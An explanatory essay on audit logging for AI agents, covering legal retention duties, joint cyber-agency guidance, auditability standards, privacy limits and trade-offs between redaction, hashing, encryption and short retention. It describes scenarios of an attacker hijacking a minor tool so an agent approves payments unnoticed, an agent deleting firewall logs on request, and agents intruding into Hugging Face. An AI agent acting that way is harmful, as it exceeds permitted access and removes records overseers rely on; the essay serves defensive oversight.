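If harm would be irreversible, the draft requires companies to keep logs until someone can identify the harm, which could be much longer than six months. But it defines harm as injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these, so the loss of a company's database often wouldn't count.

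### What official guidance asks of agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) applies to agents whatever their legal classification. Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with CISA, the US National Security Agency and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It advises organisations to monitor all of an agent's operations, including its internal processes, and to log the tools it uses, the information it retrieves, the results, its exchanges with other agents and any changes to its privileges.

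The agencies recommend first reviewing cases where an agent triggered a guardrail or a human reviewer denied an action, while keeping comprehensive logs of the rest.

One of their invented scenarios shows why the rest matters. An organisation gives an agent broad powers over contracts and payments, and an attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert, so a log that recorded only exceptions would be empty. The audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

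In another scenario, a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it, and giving agents no write access to logs. The deletion request would then be escalated to a person, and even a log that records only exceptions would include the escalation.

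ASD's ACSC and its partners say that long chains of reasoning make agent logs very large and often repetitive. They suggest storing logs efficiently without losing "critical information", but they don't specify which information is critical, which is the hardest thing to decide.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define an agent as auditable when authorised people can reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. They want developers to log reasoning traces, inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs and outcomes. They also want users to be able to inspect what an agent did on their behalf. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating system is responsible for keeping their records consistent.

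Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic recording, but it doesn't mention tamper-evidence and ties the level of detail to the system's purpose. It therefore only partly supports the claim by Bengio and colleagues that regulators are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions.

### The objection from privacy

A full log of an agent's actions also contains information about people. It can show what an employee asked for and when, and include details of customers who may not know that the company uses an agent.

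The data-minimisation principle in EU data-protection law requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. A company that keeps every prompt indefinitely in case it proves useful would struggle to meet this requirement.

France's data-protection regulator, the CNIL, applied the principle to workplace records in a December 2023 decision against Amazon's French warehouse business. Handheld scanners recorded workers' activity in great detail. The CNIL found it excessive to keep all of these data, and the performance statistics drawn from them, for 31 days. An agent log that timestamps every request could similarly let a manager measure an employee's pauses.

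The CNIL accepts detailed logs for some purposes. In 2021 it recommended that organisations, for security, log who creates, views, changes or deletes personal data, and generally keep those entries for six months to a year. Viewing a record is usually permitted, so the recommendation covers entries that an exception-only log omits. It favours recording a reference to the data rather than a copy.

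The objection is harder to answer for agents outside the high-risk rules. A company with a high-risk system can cite its legal duty to keep logs, but one with an ordinary coding agent usually has to show that its interest in keeping a log outweighs the effect on its employees and customers.

Keeping only exceptions would collect less personal data, but it could treat people unfairly. If an employee's agent made 5,000 ordinary requests and six that a rule blocked, the log would show only the six.

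### Four replies and what they cost an investigator

Separating access keeps all the evidence, but most staff would see only which agent used which tool and when, and would need a second person's approval to read the content. This would slow investigations, which could matter with a two-day reporting deadline. Staff would also have fewer chances to notice something odd. The State Department's analysts caught the 2023 mail intrusion partly because they had spent years looking at ordinary mailbox access.

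Redaction permanently removes names, passwords and similar details before the system stores an entry. An investigator can still follow a client's data from a file to an email if the software replaces the client's name with the same label everywhere, such as "Client 17", but not if it writes "removed" each time. Redaction software would probably also remove access credentials, and matching credentials linked OpenAI's records to the Hugging Face intrusion.

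Hashing would have preserved that link. The same data always produces the same hash, or fingerprint, so two companies that used the same method could have compared hashes of the credentials without storing the credentials themselves. But a hash can only confirm a match with something the investigator already has. The match also fails if a single character differs, so the hash of a customer file would not match the hash of an email into which an agent had pasted half of it. Hashing doesn't protect short data either, because an ordinary computer can quickly hash all 100 million possible eight-digit phone numbers to find the right one. A secret key prevents this, but companies with different keys can't compare their results.

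An investigator with the key can read the full content of encrypted log entries. If the company loses the key or an intruder destroys it, the content is lost. Staff must also decrypt entries before searching them for a phone number or a file name, which exposes many innocent people's data to find one relevant entry.

Keeping logs for only a short time limits how much a thief or an inquisitive manager can find. A company might delete content after 30 days, keep a bare list of actions for longer, and suspend all deletion when it discovers an incident. This works well for harm that is noticed quickly, such as a deleted database, but badly for harm that emerges slowly, such as biased hiring.

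The Hugging Face intrusion shows why the length of the retention period matters. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible. If it had kept content for 30 days and stopped deleting that day, its records would have gone back to 20 June, covering the whole attack but not the agents' first contact with Hugging Face in May. With a seven-day period, the records would have gone back only to 13 July, the last day of the intrusion.
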